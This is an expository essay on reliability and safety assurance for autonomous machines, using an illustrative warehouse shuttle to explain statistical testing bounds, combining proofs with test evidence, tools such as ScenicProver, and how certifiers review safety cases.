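The prior confidence is an added assumption and needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, experience with similar products and verification of simple safety subsystems. Experience alone accumulates slowly. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no knowledge of a development method and sees it succeed in all of *m* projects should give the next project a (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) probability of success. To reach 90 per cent, the maker would need eight earlier camera networks, all of which achieved a failure rate of one in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate for a single network takes 29,956 faultless approaches. The earlier networks must also be similar to the new one, and nobody has a convincing measure of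 similarity for software.

Because the method uses the worst case for everything the assessor leaves open, even one failure can greatly reduce confidence. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the assessor's prior allows that one of these errors practically never happens, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of faultless operation restores it. If both errors have a minimum probability, confidence can recover, but in one of their cases this takes about 10¹³ further decisions, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that ignores the type of error would require. If a log records only "failure", the result can therefore be too optimistic, even with a method designed to be conservative. The shuttle's log should record whether the camera read too high or too low, and by how much.

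The formula also assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence by adding the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed. Salako and Muhammad show that when an assessor doubts independence even slightly, worst-case confidence can first rise and then fall towards zero as faultless trials accumulate, because a very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. An assessor of the shuttle could suspect the same after thousands of faultless approaches in a dry summer.

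### Reliability models for classifiers

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use what is known about the network's behaviour around individual inputs. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate the probability of misclassifying a random input as

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Opᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls into cell *i*, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The same error rate therefore counts for more in a common scene than in a rare one.

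Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, among them that the data represent actual use, that every input in a cell has the same correct label and that errors in the cell estimates are independent. They concede that the first assumption may fail in practice, because developers often collect similar amounts of data for every category, however rare it is. Many cells contain no data, so they take the label that the network itself gives to most of the random points in each of these cells, assuming that the network does better than guessing.

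In the paper's main example, a network sorts points into two classes in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The model estimates the probability of a mistake at 0.49 per cent, with an almost identical upper limit, but the network misclassified 1.8 per cent of its test points. The estimate may be too low because the network helps to choose the answers counted as correct, which makes it seem more accurate than it is. The upper limit is also doubtful. The paper's formula gives about 0.9 per cent when applied to the printed variance, so either the variance or the limit appears to be wrong.

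Images have far too many cells to examine them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few features, estimate how common each combination is and examine only a sample of cells. This adds the assumption that the compression preserves whatever makes the network fail. The shuttle's maker would have to adapt the model further, because it is built for classifiers, which switch between labels, while a distance changes gradually.

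### What makes the numbers wrong

A confidence bound accounts only for chance in which test scenes were drawn. If the maker tests only by day but 10 per cent of real approaches are at dusk, the tests don't rule out that every approach at dusk fails. The upper bound on the failure rate for the whole yard is then about 10 per cent, even if the daytime bound is 0.1 per cent. To sample real conditions before the shuttle enters service, the maker could mount the shuttle's camera on the trucks that people already drive in the yard and draw the test scenes from those recordings.

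Wrong labels can hide failures. If the tester overlooks one over-reading in five, a limit of 0.0010 on the recorded failures means a limit of 0.00125 on the real ones. This moderate error grows if the labels come from people looking at the camera's own images, because glare that causes network errors may mislead them too. Salako and Muhammad require a labelling rule that the tester fixes beforehand and that does not depend on the output under test. Testers also tend to recheck only the failures, so corrections can only improve the score. Rechecking a random sample of passes with the same care guards against this bias.

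Repeated testing is harder to detect, because every report looks sound on its own. A network that fails once in 1,000 approaches has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the maker discards each failed test and starts again, the chance that at least one of ten tests is free of failures is about 40 per cent. The chance is the same if the maker trains ten equally poor networks and submits one that passes. The evidence record therefore has to list every attempt. A maker who plans ten attempts can compensate by reducing the chance of wrongly passing such a network from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent per test, which raises the number of approaches in each test from 2,995 to 5,296.

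Retraining changes the network that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests and the reliability claim to concern the same version of the software. If the maker adds the failed approaches to the training data and then repeats the old test, a perfect score may only show that the network has learned those scenes, so the new version must be tested on new approaches. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and see no way to gain confidence in the repair except a long period without failures.

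The earlier results are sometimes still useful, though. Zhao and colleagues extend their formula to an assessor who believes that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. If the old network completed the 830 faultless approaches and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, the new one needs another 242. At 80 per cent it needs 2,190, more than the old version needed on its own, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the network meets the target.

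A move to another yard raises a similar question, because the network stays the same while the scenes change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) criticizes existing practice for often reusing all the earlier evidence or discarding all of it, and proposes counting a weighted part instead. If the new yard has the same boxes but more glare, the maker has to justify the weight with more than the old test results, because those alone can't show how much the glare matters.

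## Combining proofs, monitoring and tests in one claim

The shuttle's maker now has a proof about the stopping distance, a test of the camera and measurements of the brakes. The certifier has to judge a single claim, that the shuttle stops more than 2 m from an obstacle. Simple rules of probability can combine this evidence, but each rule adds its own conditions. All numbers for the shuttle are again illustrative.

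### Adding up the ways to fail

According to the stopping proof, the shuttle can end up within 2 m of an obstacle only if at least one assumption fails. Suppose that a site survey and the logs have settled the conditions on the first estimate, the speed and the timing. Two assumptions remain: the camera never reads more than 1.5 m too high, and the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s². The maker tests each of them 2,995 times without a failure, which limits each failure probability to 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence. Then

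P(camera or brakes fail) ≤ P(camera fails) + P(brakes fail) ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

This rule, the union bound, does not require the two failures to be independent. If rain causes camera errors and weakens the brakes at the same time, the sum counts some approaches twice and errs on the safe side by overestimating the risk.

The confidence falls because either limit may be wrong. Each test has at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a limit that is too low, so the chance that at least one does is at most 10 per cent. The maker can therefore claim 0.002 with at least 90 per cent confidence. To claim it with 95 per cent confidence, the maker would need 97.5 per cent confidence in each limit, which takes 3,688 faultless trials of each kind.

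With 4,100 such approaches a month, a probability of 0.002 would mean that the proof no longer guarantees the clearance on about eight of them each month. Most of these would probably end harmlessly, but the maker has reason to look for a second barrier.

### Adding a monitor

The radar monitor can't be that barrier, because the camera test covers obstacles that the radar misses. The maker therefore fits a laser scanner and a second monitor, which commands full braking when the camera reads much further than the scanner. To test it, the team injects faults. On 59 randomly chosen approaches, a program adds several metres to the camera's estimates, and the monitor catches the error every time. The upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), just under 0.05, at 95 per cent confidence. Then

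P(camera fails and monitor misses it) = P(camera fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the camera fails) ≤ 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005.

With the brakes, the total is 0.00005 + 0.001 = 0.00105. Three limits could now be wrong, so the confidence is at least 85 per cent, and the new total isn't directly comparable with 0.002 at 90 per cent. If the maker recalculates all three limits from the same tests to bring the confidence back to 90 per cent, the total is about 0.0012.

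The brakes account for nearly all of the remaining probability. Even a perfect monitor would leave 0.001, so the maker should spend its next month on braking tests.

The multiplication is valid only if the injected faults represent real ones. Without the monitor, the maker would need about 59,900 faultless approaches to bring the limit for the camera down to 0.00005, so this assumption lets 59 injected faults replace almost 57,000 approaches. The team may have injected its faults on clear mornings, whereas the camera's real errors may occur mostly in fog, which also scatters the scanner's beam. Even if only one in five real camera failures happens in fog, and the scanner misses all of those, the miss rate could be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, nearly five times the limit from the test.

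The monitor also has to detect the error early enough to prevent a collision. At 10 m/s the shuttle needs 10 m to stop, so it still hits the pallet if the monitor raises the alarm at 9 m. The team should count a fault as caught only if the shuttle then stops more than 2 m from the pallet.

### The rules in ScenicProver

ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues built, applies rules of this kind automatically. It works with verification procedures. Such a procedure takes a distribution of runs and a confidence level *c*, and returns a lower limit *p* on the probability that a run satisfies a given contract. It is sound if

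P(*p* ≤ the true probability) ≥ *c*,

which is the usual condition for a confidence bound. The tool has three kinds of procedure.

- **Testing** draws a fixed number of runs at random, counts those that satisfy the contract and calculates a Clopper–Pearson limit.
- **Proof** returns 1 if a checker accepts the proof and 0 otherwise, whatever the distribution and the confidence level.
- **Assumption** returns a probability and a confidence that the user supplies. The theory simply supposes that some sound procedure produced them.

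Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the limits for two contracts, *c*₁ and *c*₂ their confidence levels, and *q* the probability that the first contract's assumption holds.

| Operation | Use | Limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Replaces a contract with a weaker one that follows from it | *p*₁ | *c*₁ |
| Composition | Joins contracts for two components | *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 | *c*₁*c*₂ |
| Conjunction and strong merge | Join two contracts for the same component | *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 | *c*₁*c*₂ |
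| Weak merge | Joins a contract for some conditions with one for the rest | *p*₁*q* + *p*₂(1 − *q*) | *c*₁*c*₂ |

The limit for composition uses the same sum as the shuttle example, but with probabilities of success instead of failure: 0.999 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.998. If each of two pieces of evidence has 95 per cent confidence, multiplying gives a combined confidence of 90.25 per cent. This is valid only if the errors in the two pieces are independent, which Vin and colleagues assume throughout. Subtracting both error rates from 100 per cent gives 90 per cent without that assumption. At the 99.9 per cent levels they use, both methods give about 99.8 per cent, so a cautious maker can subtract and report almost the same confidence.

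Weak merge is their own addition. It combines contracts (*A*₁, *G*₁) and (*A*₂, *G*₂) into one that assumes *A*₁ or *A*₂ and guarantees *G*₁ or *G*₂. Suppose the shuttle's maker had a proof for dry weather, a tested limit of 0.99 for wet weather, and dry weather on 70 per cent of approaches. The combined limit would be 1 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.997. Because the merged guarantee is *G*₁ or *G*₂, it can be weaker than one of the originals. If the dry contract limited the camera's error to 1.5 m and the wet one to 3 m, the merged contract would guarantee only 3 m.

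Because *q* is rarely known exactly, the tool uses a variant of the method when it has a proof for the first contract. It draws random scenes and checks whether the proved contract's assumption holds in each. If the assumption holds, the tool counts the scene as a success, so it only has to simulate the other scenes. This saves time when the start of a scene is enough to show whether the assumption holds, for example because the weather stays the same throughout.

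### Eight hours of simulation

In the emergency-braking example, the car must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front, and the perception system must measure the distance to within 0.1 m. In the 35 per cent of scenes where the manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and the laser both apply, the proof about the median of the three readings makes testing unnecessary. ScenicProver runs its simulations on the other 65 per cent.

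The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must never come within 1 m of the wall or the floor, and must move closer to either one when it is too far away. A median filter estimates its position by combining a satellite navigation reading, a camera-based tracking reading and the filter's previous result. Vin and colleagues assume that both sensors are accurate to 0.3 m with good satellite reception and light wind, and that the drone follows its commands closely enough in moderate wind. All these conditions hold in 53 per cent of scenes.

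The table compares the two methods after eight hours of simulation. It leaves out runs that the tool rejected.

| | Braking, baseline | Braking, combined | Drone, baseline | Drone, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs simulated | 3,594 | 3,643 | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Runs counted without simulation | 0 | 1,876 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Violations | 220 | 197 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower limit for the system | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.61% | 99.81% |
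| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For the car, the combined method gave a better limit after 15 minutes than the baseline did after eight hours. The simulations and the assumed guarantees support 95.59 per cent for perception, and Vin and colleagues assume 99 per cent for the brakes. The top-level figure is therefore 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 per cent. For the drone, neither method found a violation, so all the improvement comes from the 1,980 unsimulated scenes.

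Those scenes depend on guarantees that the argument treats as certain. The drone's result relies on three guarantees, one for each sensor and one for the drone's response to commands. If each failed in one run in 1,000, the union bound would lower the limit by 0.3 percentage points, more than the 0.2 points that the method gained.

The braking comparison is also less clear than it looks. Vin and colleagues describe the baseline as a test of the whole system, as the drone's was, but the case they print for it tests only the perception system and adds the same assumption about the brakes. A distance error of more than 0.1 m does not always bring the cars too close together, so a baseline that counted only runs in which they did come too close would probably have found fewer violations and given a better limit.

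The printed counts are also hard to reconcile. Perception failed in 5.4 per cent of the simulations outside the guaranteed conditions. If it never failed inside them, it should fail in about 3.6 per cent of runs across all conditions, but it failed in 6.1 per cent of the baseline runs, far more than chance would explain. Perhaps the simulated sensors did not meet the guarantees that the argument assumes, or the two sets of runs differed in some other way.

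In both examples, the limits apply only to simulated machines with simplified sensors. Independent evidence wouldn't change that, because an error in the brake model would affect every simulation in the same way.

### Feeding measured errors into a model

The braking argument counts a run as failed as soon as one distance estimate is off by more than 0.1 m. This overstates the risk of failure for the many machines that can recover from a single bad estimate. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead calculate whether errors add up to a failure. They study an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line.

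In their model, a table of measured errors replaces the camera and the network. They divide the position into five bands and the heading into three, run the network on 11,108 images with known answers, and count how often it confuses one band with another. These are the counts for the heading.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
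| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network outputs "left" with a probability of 2,139/7,035, or about 0.30. Probabilities like this one go into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's motion. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft gets more than 8 m from the centre line, or more than 35 degrees off course, within a given number of steps.

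The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published model. An aircraft that starts straight on the line has a probability of about 0.27 of turning right by mistake, mostly because the network wrongly outputs "left". If the controller then turns right again, which has a probability of about 0.037, the model counts the heading as over the limit. The probability of both mistakes is therefore about 0.01. This figure reflects the coarse model as well as the network, because with only three headings, any two turns in the same direction break the limit. On a real taxiway, a 1 per cent probability in two steps would be alarming. Păsăreanu and colleagues plan to use finer divisions.

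They also add a runtime guard, a set of rules that uses the activity of the network's neurons to predict when an estimate will be wrong. It accepts 9,125 of the 11,108 images, and on these the share of correct headings rises from 70 to 76 per cent. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The model with the guard has lower probabilities of failure.

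The method's main weakness is that the model draws the error at each step independently, although successive images, like the shuttle's frames, tend to share their errors. The aircraft goes off course when errors repeat in one direction. The guard has the same problem. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would occur about three times in 100 million, but ten pictures taken through a dirty lens might all be rejected. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume representative, independently drawn images and conditions that do not change over time.

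The probabilities are estimates from a sample, so they also calculated confidence intervals with a tool called FACT. FACT completed only four steps within a two-hour limit, whereas PRISM completed 30 in less than 0.1 seconds. To reach four steps, they left out of the model every misreading that never occurred in the data. For example, no image with the aircraft pointing left gave the reading "right". But zero cases in 2,101 images is still consistent with a probability of up to 0.14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Including such cases made very little difference in the only comparison FACT could complete, which covered three steps.

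A similar model might help the shuttle's maker. Any over-reading above 1.5 m violates an assumption of the stopping proof, but if a single over-reading is followed by an accurate estimate, the shuttle brakes at most one cycle late and still stops more than 1 m from the obstacle. The model would need the chance that one over-reading follows another, which the maker can estimate only from whole approaches, not from separate images.

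### When two lines of evidence fail together

The calculations so far combine evidence about different parts of the machine. A maker can also support a single claim in two ways, for example with a proof that the braking filter is correct and a long test of that filter. The British defence standard 00-55 suggested this combination. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare it to using differently designed components in one system, where each is meant to make up for mistakes in the other.

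Two arguments that each leave 10 per cent doubt would together leave only 1 per cent if their doubts were independent. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, warn against this calculation. A proof is worthless as evidence of safety if the specification is wrong. The same mistake can make a test worthless, because the tester may well have taken the rule for what counts as a failure from the specification.

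They model such a pair of arguments with a Bayesian network of six variables, including the true probability of failure and whether the specification and the tester's rule are correct. They focus on the best possible outcome, in which the proof succeeds and the test finds no failures. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof reduces the doubt left by the test alone to a third. This gain is useful but much smaller than the factor of ten in the simple calculation.

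They also found that a second argument can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. In an invented example, 100 projects have braking filters that passed all their tests. In 90, the requirement is right and the filter is safe. In the other ten, the requirement is too weak, and five of the filters are unsafe but passed because the testers relied on that requirement. After the tests, an assessor who picks a project at random can be 95 per cent confident that its filter is safe.

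Now a proof tool analyses all 100 projects. It times out on 60 of the 90 with the right requirement, which is hard to prove, and succeeds on all ten with the weak requirement, which is easy. Of the 40 projects with a successful proof, five are unsafe. The assessor's confidence falls to 87.5 per cent because the proof was more likely to succeed for an unsafe filter than for a safe one.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether such reversals occur when real experts judge real systems. In the invented case, the team could prevent the reversal by also running the tool on a filter that never brakes. If the tool accepts that filter, the requirement is too weak. Excluding the ten misleading successes would leave 30 filters with a proof, all of them safe.

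### A channel that may be perfect

The same problem arises inside the machine when a monitor is supposed to catch the camera's errors. Both may fail in fog, so the probability that both fail is not simply the product of their failure rates. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) avoids this problem for two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. One is complex and fails on a random demand with probability *p*A. The other, here the monitor, is simple enough that it may contain no faults, and the paper uses the probability that it does contain one, *p*B, instead of its failure rate.

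If both numbers are known, the probability that the system fails on a random demand is at most *p*A × *p*B. The two can be multiplied because whether the second channel contains a fault doesn't depend on the demand. Fog, for example, can make both channels fail at once, but it doesn't change whether the second channel's program has a fault. The bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty second channel fails whenever the first does.

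For the shuttle, *p*A = 0.001 and *p*B = 0.05 would again give 0.00005. The 0.05 is now a degree of belief that the monitor contains a fault. The maker could support it with a proof that the monitor's code is correct, without having to show that 59 injected faults resemble real ones. But "perfect" has to include the monitor's sensor. The shuttle's scanner fails in fog, so the monitor is certainly imperfect, *p*B is 1 and the argument gives no benefit. The argument suits monitors with simple, dependable inputs, such as one that cuts the power when the wheels turn too fast.

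The assessor's beliefs can also reintroduce dependence, because the same mistake may have spoiled both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, one additional number is enough to allow for this. Suppose the assessor sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the team has misunderstood the hazard, making both estimates meaningless. The bound becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00005, or about 0.00105. The shared doubt contributes 20 times as much to this bound as the product of the two estimates, and further proof about the monitor's code would not reduce that doubt.

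### One number for the whole case?

Some researchers want to calculate a confidence figure for the entire safety case. Nešić (2021) describes the basic idea, which is that people can treat a claim as true if the calculated belief in it exceeds a threshold. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) surveys the methods. An analyst assigns numbers to the evidence at the bottom of the argument, and an algorithm uses them to calculate confidence in the top claim. Methods that use Bayesian networks treat the numbers as probabilities. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory or subjective logic, which separate uncertainty ("we don't know") from disbelief ("probably not").

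Such a figure would help managers choose between more braking tests and more proofs, and help certifiers decide when to stop reviewing. People who refuse to use numbers still weigh the evidence, but in a way nobody can check. The shuttle's sum helps with these decisions because it shows that the brakes matter more than the monitor.

A doubt that no test measures is much harder to quantify reliably. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to continue to play a part, because claims about safety or reliability can rarely be certain. Much can depend on that judgement. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that the shuttle's failure probability is at most 0.002. If nothing is known about the other 10 per cent, the shuttle could fail every time if the expert is wrong. The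 worst-case probability of failure on the next approach is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.002, or about 10 per cent, almost all of which comes from the doubt rather than the tests.

Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples in several publications on these methods, but had little success or found the results implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service. For example, a method that averaged ten claims about the shuttle, with 0.99 for nine of them and 0 for the brakes, would give a vehicle that can't stop a high score of 0.89.

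Assurance 2.0, the approach of Bloomfield and Rushby, gives numbers a smaller role. The writer of a safety case must first build an argument whose steps are sound, and can then use subjective probabilities to measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports its claim. In the invented case of the 100 projects, this measure would show that the proof counted against the filters, since the tool succeeded for all five unsafe filters but only 35 of the 95 safe ones. Reviewers also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Any remaining doubts are recorded in the case so that someone can openly accept them. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement.

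Practitioners also seem sceptical of numerical confidence. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases for an average of 16 years. Thirteen viewed numerical confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. Several doubted that the methods work, and some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". One expected to have trouble explaining to a regulator where a figure like 86 per cent came from. Another asked whom to believe if two analysts entered different numbers.

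The work involved is another obstacle. One Bayesian method requires two numbers for every element of the argument, so a case with 500 elements needs about 1,000. All 19 participants relied on review, and 12 had used defeaters.

The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and only two had used a numerical method on a real system. One of the two was the only participant with a positive opinion, and the other's view was unclear. The survey therefore shows that the methods haven't persuaded the people they are meant for, but it provides little evidence of how well they work in practice. The one supporter said that experts find it easier to correct a starting figure than to produce one from nothing.

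In a 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, statistics, simulations, field observations and records of runtime interventions differ in strength and "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score". They want each safety case to state what the evidence depends on and where it stops applying. They also call for a general framework for combining such evidence, which they treat as an open research problem.

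The shuttle's 0.00105 is compatible with their position as long as nobody mistakes it for confidence in the whole case. It combines three measured failure rates by rules that anyone can check. It contains no number for the doubt about fog, because nobody has measured how often fog misleads the camera and blinds the scanner together. The maker could write in the safety case:

*On approaches to obstacles that the radar misses, the probability that the stopping guarantee fails is at most 0.00105, with at least 85% confidence. This limit follows from the stopping proof, 2,995 camera tests, 2,995 full stops and 59 injected faults, all without a failure. It applies only if the injected faults represent the camera's real errors. We have not tested the scanner in fog.*

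A certifier who doubts that the injected faults are representative can remove the monitor from the claim and return to 0.002 at 90 per cent confidence. If the maker had given only an overall score, such as 0.92, the certifier could not tell how much of it depended on those 59 faults.

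## Reviewing the evidence and keeping it valid

The certifier now has the shuttle's whole file, with the argument, the proofs and their records, the traces and the test results. They have far less time to judge it than the maker had to write it, and their decision must still be correct after the next software update. All numbers for the shuttle are illustrative.

### A review in six steps

The order below puts quick checks before slow ones, because rerunning a proof can take hours, and that time is wasted if the formula is the wrong one.

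1. Trace the claim to the hazard.
2. Read each formal requirement against examples, including some that the maker didn't choose.
3. List every assumption and find the evidence for it.
4. Check that each result belongs to the installed version.
5. Rerun or independently check a sample of the results.
6. Search for defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt the case.

The certifier first checks that each hazard in the maker's hazard log has a claim that deals with it. The shuttle's claim covers only stationary obstacles, so if forklifts cross the shuttle's lane, the maker has to keep them out or add another claim. The certifier should also talk to the yard's drivers and read its accident book, because the log may be incomplete.

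The second step matters because a correct program can implement a faulty requirement. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements for systems built in software, but none to faulty software.

The study of a nuclear inspection robot by Abeywickrama and colleagues contains a good exercise for this step. One of its properties is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's caution mode. The printed formula is

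P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

Here rad = 1 stands for warning-level radiation and sw = 1 for caution mode. The formula requires only that, with probability 1, both are eventually true at the same moment. A robot that ignores the first warning and reacts to the second satisfies it. A patrol that never meets warning-level radiation counts as a failure, although nothing has gone wrong. A certifier who writes down these two runs can find the mismatch without knowing how the model checker works.

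### A shuttle file with three faults

Suppose, as before, that the maker claims the stopping guarantee fails on at most 0.00105 of approaches, but somebody has planted three faults in the maker's file. The hazards and formulas are correct, so the certifier starts listing the assumptions.

| Assumption of the stopping proof | Reference in the file | What the certifier finds there |
|---|---|---|
| The first estimate is above 14.5 m, and the obstacle is then more than 12 m away | Site survey and logs | Measurements for every corner on the route |
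| No estimate is more than 1.5 m too high | Camera tests and scanner monitor | 2,995 approaches and 59 injected faults, all without a failure |
| Estimates arrive every 0.1 s, and the speed stays at or below 10 m/s | Logs of 4,100 approaches | No late estimate and no higher speed |
| The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² at once | Evidence record for the braking filter | A proof that the filter commands full braking |

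The first fault is in the last row. The filter's proof concerns the command and does not show that the brakes work, as noted under "limits" in its record. A reviewer who only checks that every assumption has a reference would miss this. Without the 2,995 full stops that supported the original claim, the file contains no evidence for an upper limit on how often the brakes fall short, so the figure of 0.00105 has no basis.

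The certifier finds the second fault when comparing versions. Network 3.2 appears in both the test report and the shuttle's configuration list, but the hashes differ. According to the training log, an engineer retrained the network 12 days after the last test to reduce needless stops, without changing the version number. The new network may well be better, but the 2,995 test approaches used the old one.

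For the third fault, the certifier checks the network verification report, which gives 460 proofs for 475 images, or 97 per cent. The maker's sampling plan lists 500 images. Comparing the two totals takes a minute and shows that 25 images are missing. Rerunning those 25 on the old network shows that each one reaches the time limit, so the correct result is 460 proofs for 500 images, or 92 per cent. Rerunning a sample of the 475 reported images would not reveal the omission, because every rerun would confirm the report. A sample of 20 images from the plan has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one missing image, and a sample of 56 has a 95 per cent chance. With a limit of ten minutes per image, 56 runs take at most 9 hours and 20 minutes.

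The omitted time-outs have the least direct effect, because the calculation of 0.00105 doesn't use the network proofs. But a maker who left unwelcome results out of one report may have done so in another. The certifier should now ask for the list of all camera tests, including interrupted approaches and tests the maker abandoned.

### Searching for defeaters

Rushby suggests a systematic way to look for defeaters. When a step derives a claim from lower claims, the reviewer imagines a situation in which the derived claim is false and checks that at least one of the lower claims rules out that situation.

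Suppose the certifier imagines the shuttle touching a pallet even though the camera is accurate, the filter brakes in time, and the shuttle stops 2.4 m short. The filter holds the brake command only until standstill, and the yard slopes there, so the brakes release and the shuttle rolls into the pallet. The hazard occurs even though every lower claim is true, as is the claim that the shuttle stops more than 2 m away. The maker needs a further claim, for example that a parking brake engages at standstill.

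To check a step from evidence to a claim, the reviewer imagines a defective component that would still pass the checks. If the maker later supplies its 2,995 full stops as evidence, the certifier could imagine brakes that weaken after ten stops in quick succession. Such brakes would pass if the testers let them cool after every stop. The maker can answer with a test of rapid, repeated stops or with logs showing that the shuttle never brakes that often.

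Rushby also describes a proposal to measure confidence by the share of defeaters that an argument withstands. He objects that an author can inflate this figure by adding many similar doubts that are easy to answer. For the shuttle, ten questions about different pallet colours would raise the score without helping anyone discover the slope.

People tend to look for information that confirms what they already believe, and Rushby expects the developers of a safety case to do the same. Motivated outsiders are better critics. DO-178C, the guidance for airliner software, similarly requires independence for 33 of its 71 objectives at the most critical level.

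### Do safety cases bring faults to light?

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so there is little evidence on whether writing or reviewing one exposes faults. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) studied a public example, the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The particle beams carry enough energy to damage the collider. When monitors detect that a beam is losing particles, the system diverts the beam into a large graphite block.

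A doctoral student and three engineers from a company that specialises in safety cases wrote the case from public documents. It has 506 elements, including 105 defeaters, and took 91.9 working days. One defeater is that damage to a signal loop might block the request to remove the beam. The answer is that a healthy loop carries a constant signal, and losing that signal counts as a request.

Three senior CERN experts then reviewed the case. Ten defeaters concerned risks that the documents did not explore or show to be under control, and the experts confirmed that all ten were relevant. The writers had marked 102 defeaters as relevant, and the experts agreed with all of them. The experts also found six that the writers had missed or wrongly dismissed, so the writers had identified 102 of the 108 relevant defeaters, or 94 per cent.

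These figures are less impressive than they look. A doubt can be relevant without revealing a fault in the machine, and CERN may already have known about a risk missing from the public documents. The 94 per cent covers only doubts that somebody in the study thought of, so a danger that both groups overlooked would not lower it. Viger and colleagues expect lower scores for less mature systems, and they did not compare the method with any other kind of safety analysis.

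The study gives better support for discussing defeaters in a group. Four people each wrote the branch for one subsystem. In joint meetings, they found six places where one branch depended on another, all connected to defeaters. For example, the claim that certain components safely absorb stray particles holds only if the beam has its normal density, which another subsystem monitors. The shuttle's braking and camera teams could find gaps between their contracts in the same way.

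Language models may help reviewers search for defeaters. In work on six safety cases, Viger and colleagues found that practitioners considered model-generated defeaters helpful. An invented defeater mainly wastes the reviewer's time, and Viger and colleagues regard this use as less risky than having a model write the argument, where an invented fact could create confidence in a false conclusion.

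The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows the danger of writing a safety case to confirm a belief that a system is safe. The aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. Rushby calls the Nimrod's safety case "egregiously flawed" and sums up the malpractice as a failure to disclose known hazards. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general as "compliance-only exercises" that provided "paper safety".

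The six steps would not reliably have prevented this. A reviewer who works only from the maker's file cannot trace a claim to a hazard the maker left out, so the certifier also needs to consult the drivers and the accident book.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "Risk Cases" to direct attention to what might go wrong. Rushby is sympathetic but would not build the whole document around doubts. The most telling questions are about how the system achieves safety, and reviewers can ask them only if someone has first explained how it is meant to work. Reviewers also cannot tell when a list of doubts is complete.

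### What the rules ask for

Nobody wrote the rules below for a yard shuttle, but they show what certifiers in aviation and road transport expect.

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on proofs. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must write the requirements in a notation with an exact meaning, show that the method never reports a false property as true, and justify every assumption. The applicant must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer.

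DO-330 explains how to qualify a tool, which means showing that people can rely on it for a particular purpose. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. Proof tools fall into the two least demanding of the five levels of rigour because they can only fail to detect an error, whereas a code generator can introduce one into the software.

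In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. By that reasoning, an AI tool that writes proofs for Lean might not need qualification, because Lean checks every proof. The applicant would still have to justify relying on Lean.

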